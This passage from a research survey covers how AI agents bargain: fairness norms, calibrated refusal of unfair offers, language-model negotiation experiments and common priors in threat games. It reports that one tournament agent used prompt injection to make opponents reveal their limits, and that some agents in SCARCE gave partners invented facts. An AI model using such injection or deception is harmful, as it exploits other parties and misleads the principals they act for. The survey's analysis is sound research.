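In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent can also mistake behaviour that follows a different fairness norm for cheating. Suppose the favoured player is utilitarian and the other is inequity-averse. The inequity-averse agent takes a disagreement coin, which its welfare function allows as compensation. The utilitarian agent's cooperative policy was to take the cooperation coin, so the utilitarian agent classifies the move as defection and starts to punish. It can punish by waiting, because neither player can collect a cooperation coin alone. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing moves that were aimed at optimising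 an impartial welfare function.

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of permitted policies, a test for whether someone has deviated from them, and a punishment for deviating. An agent can therefore comply fully with its own norm and still be punished for failing the other agent's test. They also prove that, in some repeated games, two agents can punish each other forever even though each follows a policy that is optimal for its own welfare function. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, A's agent would then always play Bach and B's agent would always play Stravinsky.

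### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The agent then works as follows:

1. It picks one welfare function from its set and plays accordingly.
2. If the other agent seems to be following a different welfare function, it draws again from its own set. In the experiments, each function in the set was equally likely.
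3. If the other agent's behaviour looks like real defection, it punishes as before.

Suppose the agents in Bach or Stravinsky each accept two rules, the utilitarian one, which selects Bach, and the egalitarian one, which selects Stravinsky. If A's agent starts with Bach and B's with Stravinsky, both get 0, recognise the disagreement and draw a rule again at random. Each draw gives them an even chance of matching, so they need two draws on average. If B's agent accepts only the egalitarian rule, A's agent keeps drawing until it gets that rule too. But if A's agent accepts only the utilitarian rule and B's only the egalitarian one, they never match. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky experiments, coordination failed only when the agents accepted no rule in common.

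In the asymmetric Coin Game results below, a score of 1 means the best outcome under one of the welfare functions, and 0 means complete failure.

| | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1 inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is inequity-averse, they score only 0.12. Making player 2 flexible raises this to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raises it to 0.91. But if they swap welfare functions, they score 0.92 without any flexibility. This is probably because player 2 gains less from the cooperation coin, and a utilitarian in that position never asks for compensation, so its partner has nothing to punish. If so, different ideas of fairness lead to conflict mainly when each agent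 claims more than the other will grant.

The method has practical limits. The developer has to list the welfare functions in advance, and the agent needs to know the other agent's rewards to recognise which function that agent is following. Random drawing also becomes slow as the list grows. If both lists contain the same ten functions, two agents would need ten draws on average to match. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent should favour the functions its counterpart is most likely to use.

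### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent follows whatever rule a stubborn partner insists on. To see how this affects developers, we let each one choose between a flexible agent, which accepts both rules, and a stubborn agent, which accepts only the rule its own firm prefers. The table shows the average payoffs in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, excluding the first few rounds, when the agents may fail to match.

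| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A's agent is stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, so their average payoffs are the same as under the fair coin that Nash's rule selects. But if B's agent is flexible, A's developer gets 4 instead of 3 by choosing a stubborn one. Likewise, if A's agent is flexible, B's developer gets 2 instead of 1.5 by choosing a stubborn one. This is a game of Chicken, so the bargaining problem has moved from the agents to their developers. If neither developer can see the other's choice, there is also an equilibrium in which each chooses a stubborn agent with probability one third. Both agents are then stubborn one time in nine, and both firms do worse on average than with two flexible agents.

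Intermediate designs have the same problem. A's developer could keep both rules on the list but have its agent draw the utilitarian one 90% of the time. If B's developer does the same with the egalitarian rule, the agents have an 18% chance of matching on each draw and need between five and six draws on average, instead of two.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robustness and exploitability is general. Suppose it is an equilibrium for both agents to follow A's rule, and also for both to follow B's, but each agent insists on the rule its own firm prefers. A's agent can't do better this way than by adopting B's rule, because otherwise following B's rule would not be an equilibrium. A's developer could avoid the loss by building an agent that adopts B's rule whenever B insists. But B then gains by insisting, so agreeing on A's rule is no longer an equilibrium. This remains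 true even if the agents can exchange reliable messages.

Agents could also follow a higher-order norm, meaning a rule for deciding which rule to use. For example, they could agree to toss a coin whenever their welfare functions differ. The developers would still have to accept the same higher-order norm, and a firm that expects to get its way by being stubborn has little reason to do so. (Safe Pareto improvements take another approach and try to make the resulting conflict less harmful.)

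### Refusing unfair offers with a calibrated probability

An agent can also keep its own idea of fairness and make sure that others don't profit from ignoring it. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

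His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which constant cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, but the other player thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you accept (11, 13), you reward the other player for its view of fairness and give others a reason to adopt similar views. But you can safely accept (10, 11). You both do better than with constant defection, and the other player gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing with you.

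In the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or refuse, but it can apply the same principle by randomly refusing some offers it considers unfair. Suppose the players are dividing 100, the responder thinks 50 each is fair, and the proposer demands 60. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or about 83%, the proposer gets slightly less on average than the 50 it would have got by asking for an even split.

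More generally, let x be the proposer's demand, F the share that the responder thinks the proposer should get, and d what the proposer gets after a refusal. For any demand above F, the responder accepts with a probability just below (F − d)/(x − d). Multiplying all the proposer's payoffs by ten doesn't change this fraction, so the responder doesn't need to compare the proposer's units with its own. If the proposer could get 20 elsewhere, the limit for a demand of 60 drops from 83% to 75%, because the proposer loses less from a refusal.

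The table shows the average results at the limit, with d = 0.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

A responder that always refused offers below 50 would deter greedy proposers just as well, but by refusing them only some of the time, at random, the players lose less over small disagreements. If the proposer insists on keeping 60 of the 100, they lose 16.7 between them on average instead of the full 100.

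But this loss is still large if both sides are sincere. Suppose A believes that it deserves 60, B believes in an even split, and both apply Yudkowsky's principle. If A makes the offer, A averages 50 and B 33.3. If B offers an even split, A thinks that B should get only 40 and accepts with a probability of 40/50, so each averages 40 and together they lose 20. A could avoid the loss by offering 50 each, but it would see this as giving in to an unfair demand. Unless one of them changes its mind, they take this kind of loss every time they meet.

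In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful arrangement, in which each party gets what the other considers its fair share. A would get 50 and B 40, with only 10 lost. Neither would do worse than under random refusal, whoever made the offer. One commenter objected that each party's claim would then affect only the other's payoff. If A raised its claim from 60 to 70, B would get 30 instead of 40 and A would still get 50. A party with even a slight wish to harm or threaten the other could therefore exaggerate without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version wastes more, but it discourages exaggeration by reducing the exaggerating party's own payoff too.

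*Cooperative Oracles* formalises Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but doesn't specify which outcomes belong in the set. Yudkowsky also assumes that the agent already has a definition of fairness, so any of the four bargaining rules could supply it.

In practice, random refusal would also depend on several other conditions:

- **The proposer has to know about the policy and believe it.** A responder that has already received an offer of 40 loses by refusing it. Yudkowsky's agents can read each other's source code, which most commercial agents can't.
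- **The responder has to know what the proposer stands to gain.** A seller that exaggerates its costs can make a demand of 60 look like 50.
- **The proposer must not be able to simply try again.** If the responder accepts a demand of 60 with a probability of 80%, the proposer averages 48. With a second attempt, its chance of success rises to 96% and its average to 57.6. Yudkowsky notes that the responder has to take such opportunities into account.
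- **Most other responders have to do something similar.** If more than one in six always accept a demand of 60 and the rest accept it 80% of the time, demanding 60 pays better than asking for 50.

### Tests with language models

Unlike Stastny and colleagues' agents, agents built on language models can discuss fairness. Recent experiments with them come close to testing both remedies, but they mostly vary the instructions rather than giving the agents a procedure for switching rules or refusing offers.

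Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small language model, bargain over road space, one for autonomous vehicles and the other for human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both publicly claimed a share of the road, and they reached agreement once their claims added up to no more than the whole. The researchers told each agent either to get as much as possible or to seek a division fair to both sides. Two agents told to get as much as possible agreed in 32% of trials, and two told to be fair agreed in 99%. When only one was told to be fair, they agreed in 84% of trials if that agent represented autonomous vehicles and 55% if it represented human drivers.

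This matches the pattern in the table of flexible and stubborn agents, except that pairs of fair agents often left part of the road unclaimed. Only 73% of their trials met the researchers' standard for efficient use, compared with nearly all of the agreements between aggressive agents. The instruction to "be fair" also evidently left agents a lot of room to disagree about what was fair. When given background information about traffic and safety, a fair agent representing human drivers justified its claims by citing humans' variable reaction times and need for larger safety margins. When the researchers removed this information, its rate of agreement with an aggressive opponent rose from 55% to 70%.

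Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, found a related problem when they asked language models to judge their own share of a treasure. Three models that could see everyone's share reasoned about proportionality or envy when asked whether their share was acceptable, but about their own payoff when asked whether they wanted to swap with someone else. An agent that switches norms has to infer which rule its partner is following, which will be difficult if the partner's rule depends on how someone words the question.

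*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict Stastny and colleagues. Pairs of agents shared a pool of resources for their private projects, talked for up to five turns each and then placed orders. If the orders exceeded the supply, both got nothing. When their interests conflicted most, pairs of different models did at least as well as the better of the two did with a copy of itself. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together achieved 80% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 64% and 68% when each was paired with a copy of itself.

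In Yao and colleagues' games, however, both agents had the same maximum reward, and the best joint outcome could equally favour either one. Agents with different impartial welfare functions would have little to disagree about in such a game. The agents could have taken turns getting the larger reward, but they rarely did, and this pattern held over all four rounds in only 2% of the games with unchanged projects. The experiment shows that different models can work well together, but it doesn't test what happens when their ideas of fairness clash. It also shows how hard such a clash would be to recognise. A language model acting as judge found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 42% of the rounds in which orders exceeded supply, sometimes apparently because they had lost track of it. A partner would have to distinguish such lapses from cheating and from following a different norm.

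Repeated versions of Bach or Stravinsky are closer to the original experiment. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did badly against an agent that alternated between the two options, because it kept choosing the one it preferred. The models in *FAIRGAME* (2025) got better at matching over repeated rounds, but coordinated much less when the researchers gave them "selfish" personalities. Neither experiment shows whether the models would adopt another agent's principle of fairness, since an agent can learn to match simply by copying its partner's last move.

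The evidence on refusal is weaker. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had one agent propose how to divide ten tokens and another accept or refuse. When the proposals were respectful and well explained, the responder always accepted an even split. It accepted a 6:4 split 60% of the time in a collaborative setting and never in a competitive one, and it always refused 7:3 in the collaborative setting. Under the calibrated rule, a responder could accept 6:4 up to 83% of the time and 7:3 up to 71%, so these responders were stricter than deterrence requires. But the reported spread suggests that the 60% means three acceptances in five trials, which is far too few to estimate a probability. In a different bargaining game, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers. If many agents do the same,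 unfair demands will be profitable even when some responders refuse them.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) gave three representatives, all played by the same model, a veto over a proposed plan. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group. For each of the 83 offers that would have reduced a group's points, that group's representative voted no. This is a simpler test than calibrated refusal, because a representative only has to compare the offer with what its group would get without it. An unfair offer that still leaves the responder better off is harder to judge.

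Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might deliberate together about which principles to use, for instance by debating the axioms behind the bargaining rules. Language models show early signs of being able to negotiate over norms. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents competing for limited slots sometimes settled on a shared norm, such as giving priority to the earliest deadline. Some agents also told different partners different things, including invented facts, to get the outcome they preferred.

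*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models to work through value conflicts, using other language models to judge whether they have reached agreement and to assign rewards. This training could make agents better at finding common ground, but an agent that has learned to value agreement for its own sake may also give in to a stubborn partner. To check for this, we would need to measure how much the trained agents concede to partners that never compromise.

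*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents make commitments to one another based on their values, which would cover more situations than an agreement about a single outcome. It leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. Calibrated refusal is a partial answer, because an agent gains nothing by claiming more than its partner thinks is fair. However, an agent that sincerely believes its claim faces the same penalty.

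## How do current AI agents divide gains when they negotiate?

A firm will usually tell an agent buying its supplies to get a good deal rather than to be fair. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how language-model agents bargain with one another when their instructions are closer to that goal.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a buyer and a seller negotiate a supply contract. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units). The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. With high demand, the best order is 80 units, which gives them an expected profit of about 2,160 to divide.

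In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents haggled over vehicles, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a chair, a tenancy and a job. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents spent a week buying and selling the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market where customers' agents look for a restaurant or contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order.

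| Experiment | Models | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, up to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 9,840 negotiations |
| Zhu and colleagues | nine from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 50 products at five budgets for each pairing |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini only | about 120,000 negotiations |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 782 deals in four runs of the market |
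| Bansal and colleagues | several, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash | up to 100 customers and 300 businesses |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the rankings of particular models are probably out of date.

### How often agents agree

When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, Liang and Xu's agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit. In the tournament, the entry with the best overall results agreed in only 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates. The tournament used a small, older model and reminded agents that they could walk away. In Anthropic's market, agents could approach anyone, and they made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items in the run that counted.

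A high agreement rate can hide bad deals. In Liang and Xu's tests, 36% of the contracts with GPT-4o-mini would have lost money for one side, even though the agents were instructed to refuse such terms. The three strongest models never accepted such terms when they negotiated with copies of themselves. In one of the five budget settings Zhu and colleagues used, the buyer could spend only 80% of the seller's cost, so the agents should have refused to make a deal. Some agreed anyway, and across all settings Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases.

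Agents also took longer to agree than theory predicts, averaging three rounds compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Liang and Xu multiplied each agent's payoff by its patience factor for every extra round. With a factor of 0.4, a profit of 100 is worth only 16 if the agents agree in round three. After this discounting, the agents kept 66% of the available profit, compared with 96% in equilibrium. The loss is partly a product of the design, since a round takes software only a few seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

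### Who gets the larger share?

In theory, the more patient side does better. Suppose the buyer's patience factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, and that both know the demand. Let b be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and s the seller's share when the seller proposes. The seller accepts any offer of at least 0.9s, because that is what waiting one more round is worth to it. The buyer therefore offers 0.9s and keeps b = 1 − 0.9s. By the same reasoning, s = 1 − 0.4b. Solving the two equations gives b ≈ 0.16 and s ≈ 0.94, so the buyer gets about 16% if it proposes first and about 6% if the seller does.

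Liang and Xu calculate that, accounting for private information about demand, this impatient buyer should get about 13% on average. The language-model buyers got 40%. With the patience factors reversed, the buyer should get about 91% but got 71%. Both results are closer to an equal split than predicted. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would all pick an equal split if the firms measured payoffs in money and did not discount them for delay.

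However, this average hides large differences between models. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit for each pairing of the three strongest models.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro buys** | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59% | 61% | 91% |

When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiate, the buyer takes 91% of the gains on average across four patience settings. Even if the buyer took everything in three of them, it must have taken about two thirds in the fourth. Qwen3-Max therefore seems to concede heavily as a seller, whatever its patience.

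In Liang and Xu's results, Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller. They describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, where its buyers average 67%, but that average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the seller that conceded most. Qwen3-Max's own buyers faced that seller only in self-play, so their mixed-pairing average excludes it. If the buying and selling firms could each choose among Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2, the only equilibrium would be for the buyer to use Qwen3-Max and the seller to use GPT-5.2. A developer that tested Qwen3-Max only in self-play would expect its buyers to get 91%, but they get about 60% against other companies' models.

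### Stronger agents against weaker ones

Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually gets the better terms. When Liang and Xu used GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer got 41.9% of the profit. Upgrading only the buyer to GPT-5.2 raised its share to 52.3%, and upgrading only the seller lowered the buyer's share to 35.2%. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, the buyer got 37.9%. Each side therefore gets a larger share by upgrading, whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, the buyer gets a smaller share than if neither had.

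Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern among models from different companies. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with deals in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced one side. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more, and weaker sellers received 7–14% less. These are percentages of the price, so a seller's loss of profit can be much larger. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the original price, a 14% lower price removes 70% of its profit. The averages mainly reflect expensive items such as houses and cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

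Anthropic's trial is smaller, but it randomly assigned models to real people. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The average price was about $20. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Because the agents chose their own trading partners, some of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

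The participants with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customers may therefore put little pressure on companies to provide better negotiators.

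A stronger agent can gain without the other side losing when a contract sets quantity as well as price, because better agents can increase the joint profit. In Liang and Xu's self-play tests, the three strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit and the three weakest 91.0%. In a negotiation over only the price of a single item, every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

Competition could protect a customer with a weak agent, because an offer from another seller improves the customer's disagreement point. This works only if the agent compares offers. Bansal and colleagues found that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Customers' total gains also fell when the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with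 GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The study did not measure how strong and weak agents divide a profit.

### What instructions change

All the agents in the tournament ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from their instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while dominant agents claimed more per deal. This resembles the choice between flexible and stubborn agents in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game.

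The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in ordinary messages. The commands made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, and the entry then pressed them for those terms. The agents it faced rated it in the bottom 4% of entries. This is closer to a security failure than to skilful bargaining, but a principal still loses money when its agent reveals its limits.

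Anthropic found no statistically significant effect from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. This finding is compatible with the tournament's result because the tournament's entrants refined detailed strategies over several days, while Anthropic's participants gave a few preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. A small effect could also easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

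Facts about the principal can matter more than advice on negotiating style. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyers with the largest budgets got discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest budgets. Some agents revealed a budget above the retail price and then paid more than retail.

Liang and Xu report that their main factors, which don't include the company that made the model, explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 90% of that 15%. Liang and Xu also told each agent the other's patience factor. In a real negotiation, a firm could instruct its agent to claim to be patient, and the other agent would have to decide whether to believe it.

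### What models offer when nobody haggles

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small or older models on this task, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using ten neutral wordings repeated ten times each. Most models typically gave away half. People give away about 28% on average, according to a review of human experiments that the paper cites.

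Some models often gave away more than half, which is hard to explain as a concern for equality. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard formula for such concerns. If a player gets x and the other gets y, the player's satisfaction is:

- x − α(y − x) if the player gets less than the other
- x − β(x − y) if the player gets at least as much

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. A dictator with β above one half gives away exactly half, and one with β below one half keeps everything. If neither α nor β is negative, a dictator following the formula never gives away more than half, because if it did, keeping a little more would both earn it money and reduce the gap.

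The formula can also be used to measure refusals in the ultimatum game. A responder offered x out of 10 accepts if x is greater than α(10 − 2x). If it starts accepting at 3, its α is 0.75, and if it starts at 4, its α is 2. α was around 2 for the collaborative responders in the earlier ten-token experiment and close to 0 for the agents that accepted most offers in another bargaining game. The models and instructions differed, so neither figure applies to language models in general.

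Small changes to the task can greatly affect how agents divide gains. Einwiller and colleagues found that the long default instructions of DeepSeek's chatbot made Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini more generous, while short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually had little effect. Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout.

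*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models rejected unfair offers more often when put in a sad or disgusted state, as people do. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites earlier work in which models cooperated more when prompted in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. That work used games with fixed payoffs for cooperating or defecting, so the result may not apply to dividing a sum.

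A dictator-game result is also a poor guide to how an agent will negotiate for a principal, because the model has no use for the money and no instruction to earn any. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave away more than half in the dictator game, but when Liang and Xu told the newer Gemini-3-Pro to maximise profit, it claimed 82–92% of the total in its first offers. The change of task probably explains more of this difference than the change of model does.

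### Why do models favour even splits?

Models don't seem to follow a stable norm of equal division. The way they divide gains can change with the abbreviation used for Bitcoin, and the lopsided deals between copies of Qwen3-Max show that at least one model abandons equality when it negotiates. A stable norm would let other agents predict the models' behaviour and plan around it.

Models may instead be imitating human text. Their dictator-game results may match what people write about fairness, though not what people do, since people give away much less than half. *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that the effects of emotion in the ultimatum game could appear because the game is so widely studied that the findings are in the training data. A model trained on descriptions of the experiment could reproduce its results without having a view on fairness.

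A third explanation is that companies train models to be agreeable, which fits the dictators that gave away more than half. Liang and Xu doubt that a general effect of training on human feedback explains their results, because it should push every company's models in the same direction, but the direction differs between companies. This is good evidence against a shared bias towards buyers, but weaker evidence against agreeableness. When a model negotiates with itself, both sides are equally agreeable, so the effect may cancel out. Companies may also train their models to be agreeable to different degrees.

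A different kind of dictator game could show which norm, if any, a model follows. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which the dictator has $100 and the other player receives $4 for every dollar given up. If we treat zero for both as the disagreement point, the four bargaining rules no longer all allow the same answer:

| The dictator gives up | Dictator keeps | Other player gets | Consistent with |
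|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $0 | self-interest |
| $20 | $80 | $80 | egalitarian rule |
| $50 | $50 | $200 | Nash's rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, or a habit of answering "half" |
| $100 | $0 | $400 | utilitarian rule |

An ultimatum game can show whether a model follows Nash's rule or just splits everything in half out of habit. Suppose the players divide 100 and the responder gets 20 if it refuses. Nash's rule then gives the responder 60 and the proposer 40, while a proposer with the habit still offers 50. To check that the answer reflects a stable norm, researchers would need to repeat the test in several languages and disguise it as an ordinary business problem, so that models don't recognise the famous experiment.

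To find out where the behaviour comes from, researchers could run the same tests on one model before and after its training as an assistant. If even splits appear only afterwards, that training is the likely cause. If they appear from the start but disappear when the game is disguised, imitation is more likely. Liang and Xu say that explaining the differences between companies' models would require varying the assistant training while keeping the underlying model fixed.

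Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) identifies a pattern in this activity that corresponds to altruism, then strengthens or weakens it. In the dictator game, the model's explanations used the word "utility" an average of 1.5 times per answer when the pattern was weakened, compared with 0.02 times when it was strengthened. This shows that generosity and the reasons a model gives for it can shift together, but not whether the original pattern came from human text or from later training.

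For a principal, where the behaviour comes from matters less than whether it lasts under pressure from another agent. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) argues that a machine's refusal of an offer lacks the social meaning of a person's refusal, which gives up money to enforce a norm. A machine's refusal can still deter unfair offers if proposers expect it. Researchers could pair a model with agents that demand 60, 70 or 80 out of 100 over many rounds, and record whether the model keeps refusing and whether the demands come down.

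## Must agents have compatible beliefs about one another?

Agents that agree about fairness can still fail to reach a deal because of what they believe about each other. The difficulty comes from private information, which is anything one agent knows and the other doesn't, such as its costs, alternatives or commitments.

### Bargaining with private information

In the patent dispute between firms A and B, the patent is worth 10 and a lawsuit costs each side 2. Suppose now that only A knows how strong its case is. A strong case has an 80% chance of winning and a weak one 40%, so going to court is worth 6 to A if its case is strong and 2 if it is weak. B makes a single offer, and if A refuses, they go to court. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) analyses a game of this form.

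B should offer either 6, which A accepts whether its case is strong or weak, or 2, which A accepts only if its case is weak. An offer of 6 leaves B with 4, and an accepted offer of 2 leaves B with 8. If A refuses the offer of 2, its case must be strong, so B pays 2 for a lawsuit that gives it a 20% chance of winning 10, and its expected payoff is 0. If B assigns probability q to a strong case, the low offer is therefore worth 8(1 − q) to B on average, which is more than 4 whenever q is below one half.

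This solution is a Bayesian equilibrium. Each agent does the best it can given what it knows, the probabilities it assigns to what it doesn't know, and the other agent's strategy. In the standard version, which Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s, these probabilities come from a common prior. Each agent starts from this prior, knows that the others do too, and then updates on its private information. In the patent game, the common prior is q.

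A doesn't need to know q here, because it only has to compare B's offer with its own prospects in court. But when the agent with private information moves first, it has to predict the other agent's response, which depends on what the other agent believes.

### A threat that goes wrong

Clifton shows how such a prediction can fail in a game between a threatener and its target. Suppose A's agent demands a payment of 2 from B and threatens to cut off a vital supply if B refuses. If A's agent carried out the threat, B would lose 10 and A would lose 5. B's agent can't tell whether A's agent has bound itself to carry out the threat or is bluffing.

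If B's agent thinks that A's agent is committed with probability c, it expects B to lose 10c on average by refusing and 2 by giving in. B's agent therefore gives in only if c is above 0.2. A committed agent makes the threat only if it expects B's agent to give in.

Suppose A's agent can commit and believes that B's figure is 0.3. It expects B's agent to pay, because with that figure B would expect to lose 3 on average by refusing. But B's figure is 0.1, so B's agent expects to lose only 1 by refusing, and it refuses. A's agent carries out the threat, so B loses 10 and A loses 5. Each agent acted sensibly on its own beliefs. B's figure may even have been accurate, if one in ten such threateners is committed.

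The example assumes that bluffers lose nothing by making the same announcement, so every bluffer makes it and B's agent learns nothing from it. If only 40% of bluffers made it, hearing it would raise the probability B assigns to the threat being genuine from 0.1 to about 0.22, and B's agent would pay.

The table shows what happens when A's agent is able to commit.

| | B's figure is 0.1 | B's figure is 0.3 |
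|---|---|---|
| **A's agent thinks it is 0.1** | no threat | no threat |
| **A's agent thinks it is 0.3** | B refuses, A carries out the threat | B pays 2 |

With a common prior, A's agent is right about B's figure, and nobody carries out a threat in this game. But extortion can still succeed. If the common prior is 0.3, B pays, even when the threat is a bluff. B would do better if its figure were 0.3 and A's agent wrongly thought it was 0.1.

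Clifton calls the task of getting separately built agents to start from the same probabilities the prior selection problem. It is partly a bargaining problem, since B gains if the agents settle on a low figure and A gains if they settle on a high one. The agents could report their figures and adopt the average, but Clifton points out that the target would then want to understate its own. If both figures are really 0.3 and B's agent reports 0, the average drops to 0.15 and B no longer has to pay. (Agreeing in advance on how to estimate the figure from shared data would leave less room for this.)

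The agents don't need a common prior to avoid the failed threat. A's agent already knows whether it is committed, so it doesn't need to agree with B's estimate. It only needs to know whether that estimate is above 0.2. If it thinks B's estimate is 0.9 when it is 0.3, the outcome is the same, because both are above 0.2.

In a slightly more complex game, a common prior isn't enough either. Suppose that one target in five loses 4 by giving in, instead of 2, and so gives in only if it puts the chance that the other agent is committed above 0.4. Both agents know this and put that chance at 0.3, but only B's agent knows which kind of target B is. A committed agent that makes the threat has an 80% chance of gaining 2 and a 20% chance of losing 5, an average gain of 0.6. It therefore makes the threat, and one time in five the target refuses and the agent has to carry out the threat.

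### Should rational agents start from the same beliefs?

Harsanyi argued for the common prior on the grounds that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusions, so any difference in their beliefs must come from a difference in their information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two agents with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that if the probabilities they assign to an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

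Many economists find this hard to reconcile with how often apparently rational people disagree in public. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat utilities as personal but not probabilities. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, on which much of economics rests, derives both separately for each decision maker. On this view, two firms with the same information need not assign the same probabilities, just as they need not want the same things.

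Hanson (2006) argues for common priors on different grounds. He claims that agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. For example, two agents' priors might differ only because of random choices made during training. If each agent accepts that the other's random choices were no worse than its own, it is hard to see why either should trust its own priors more.

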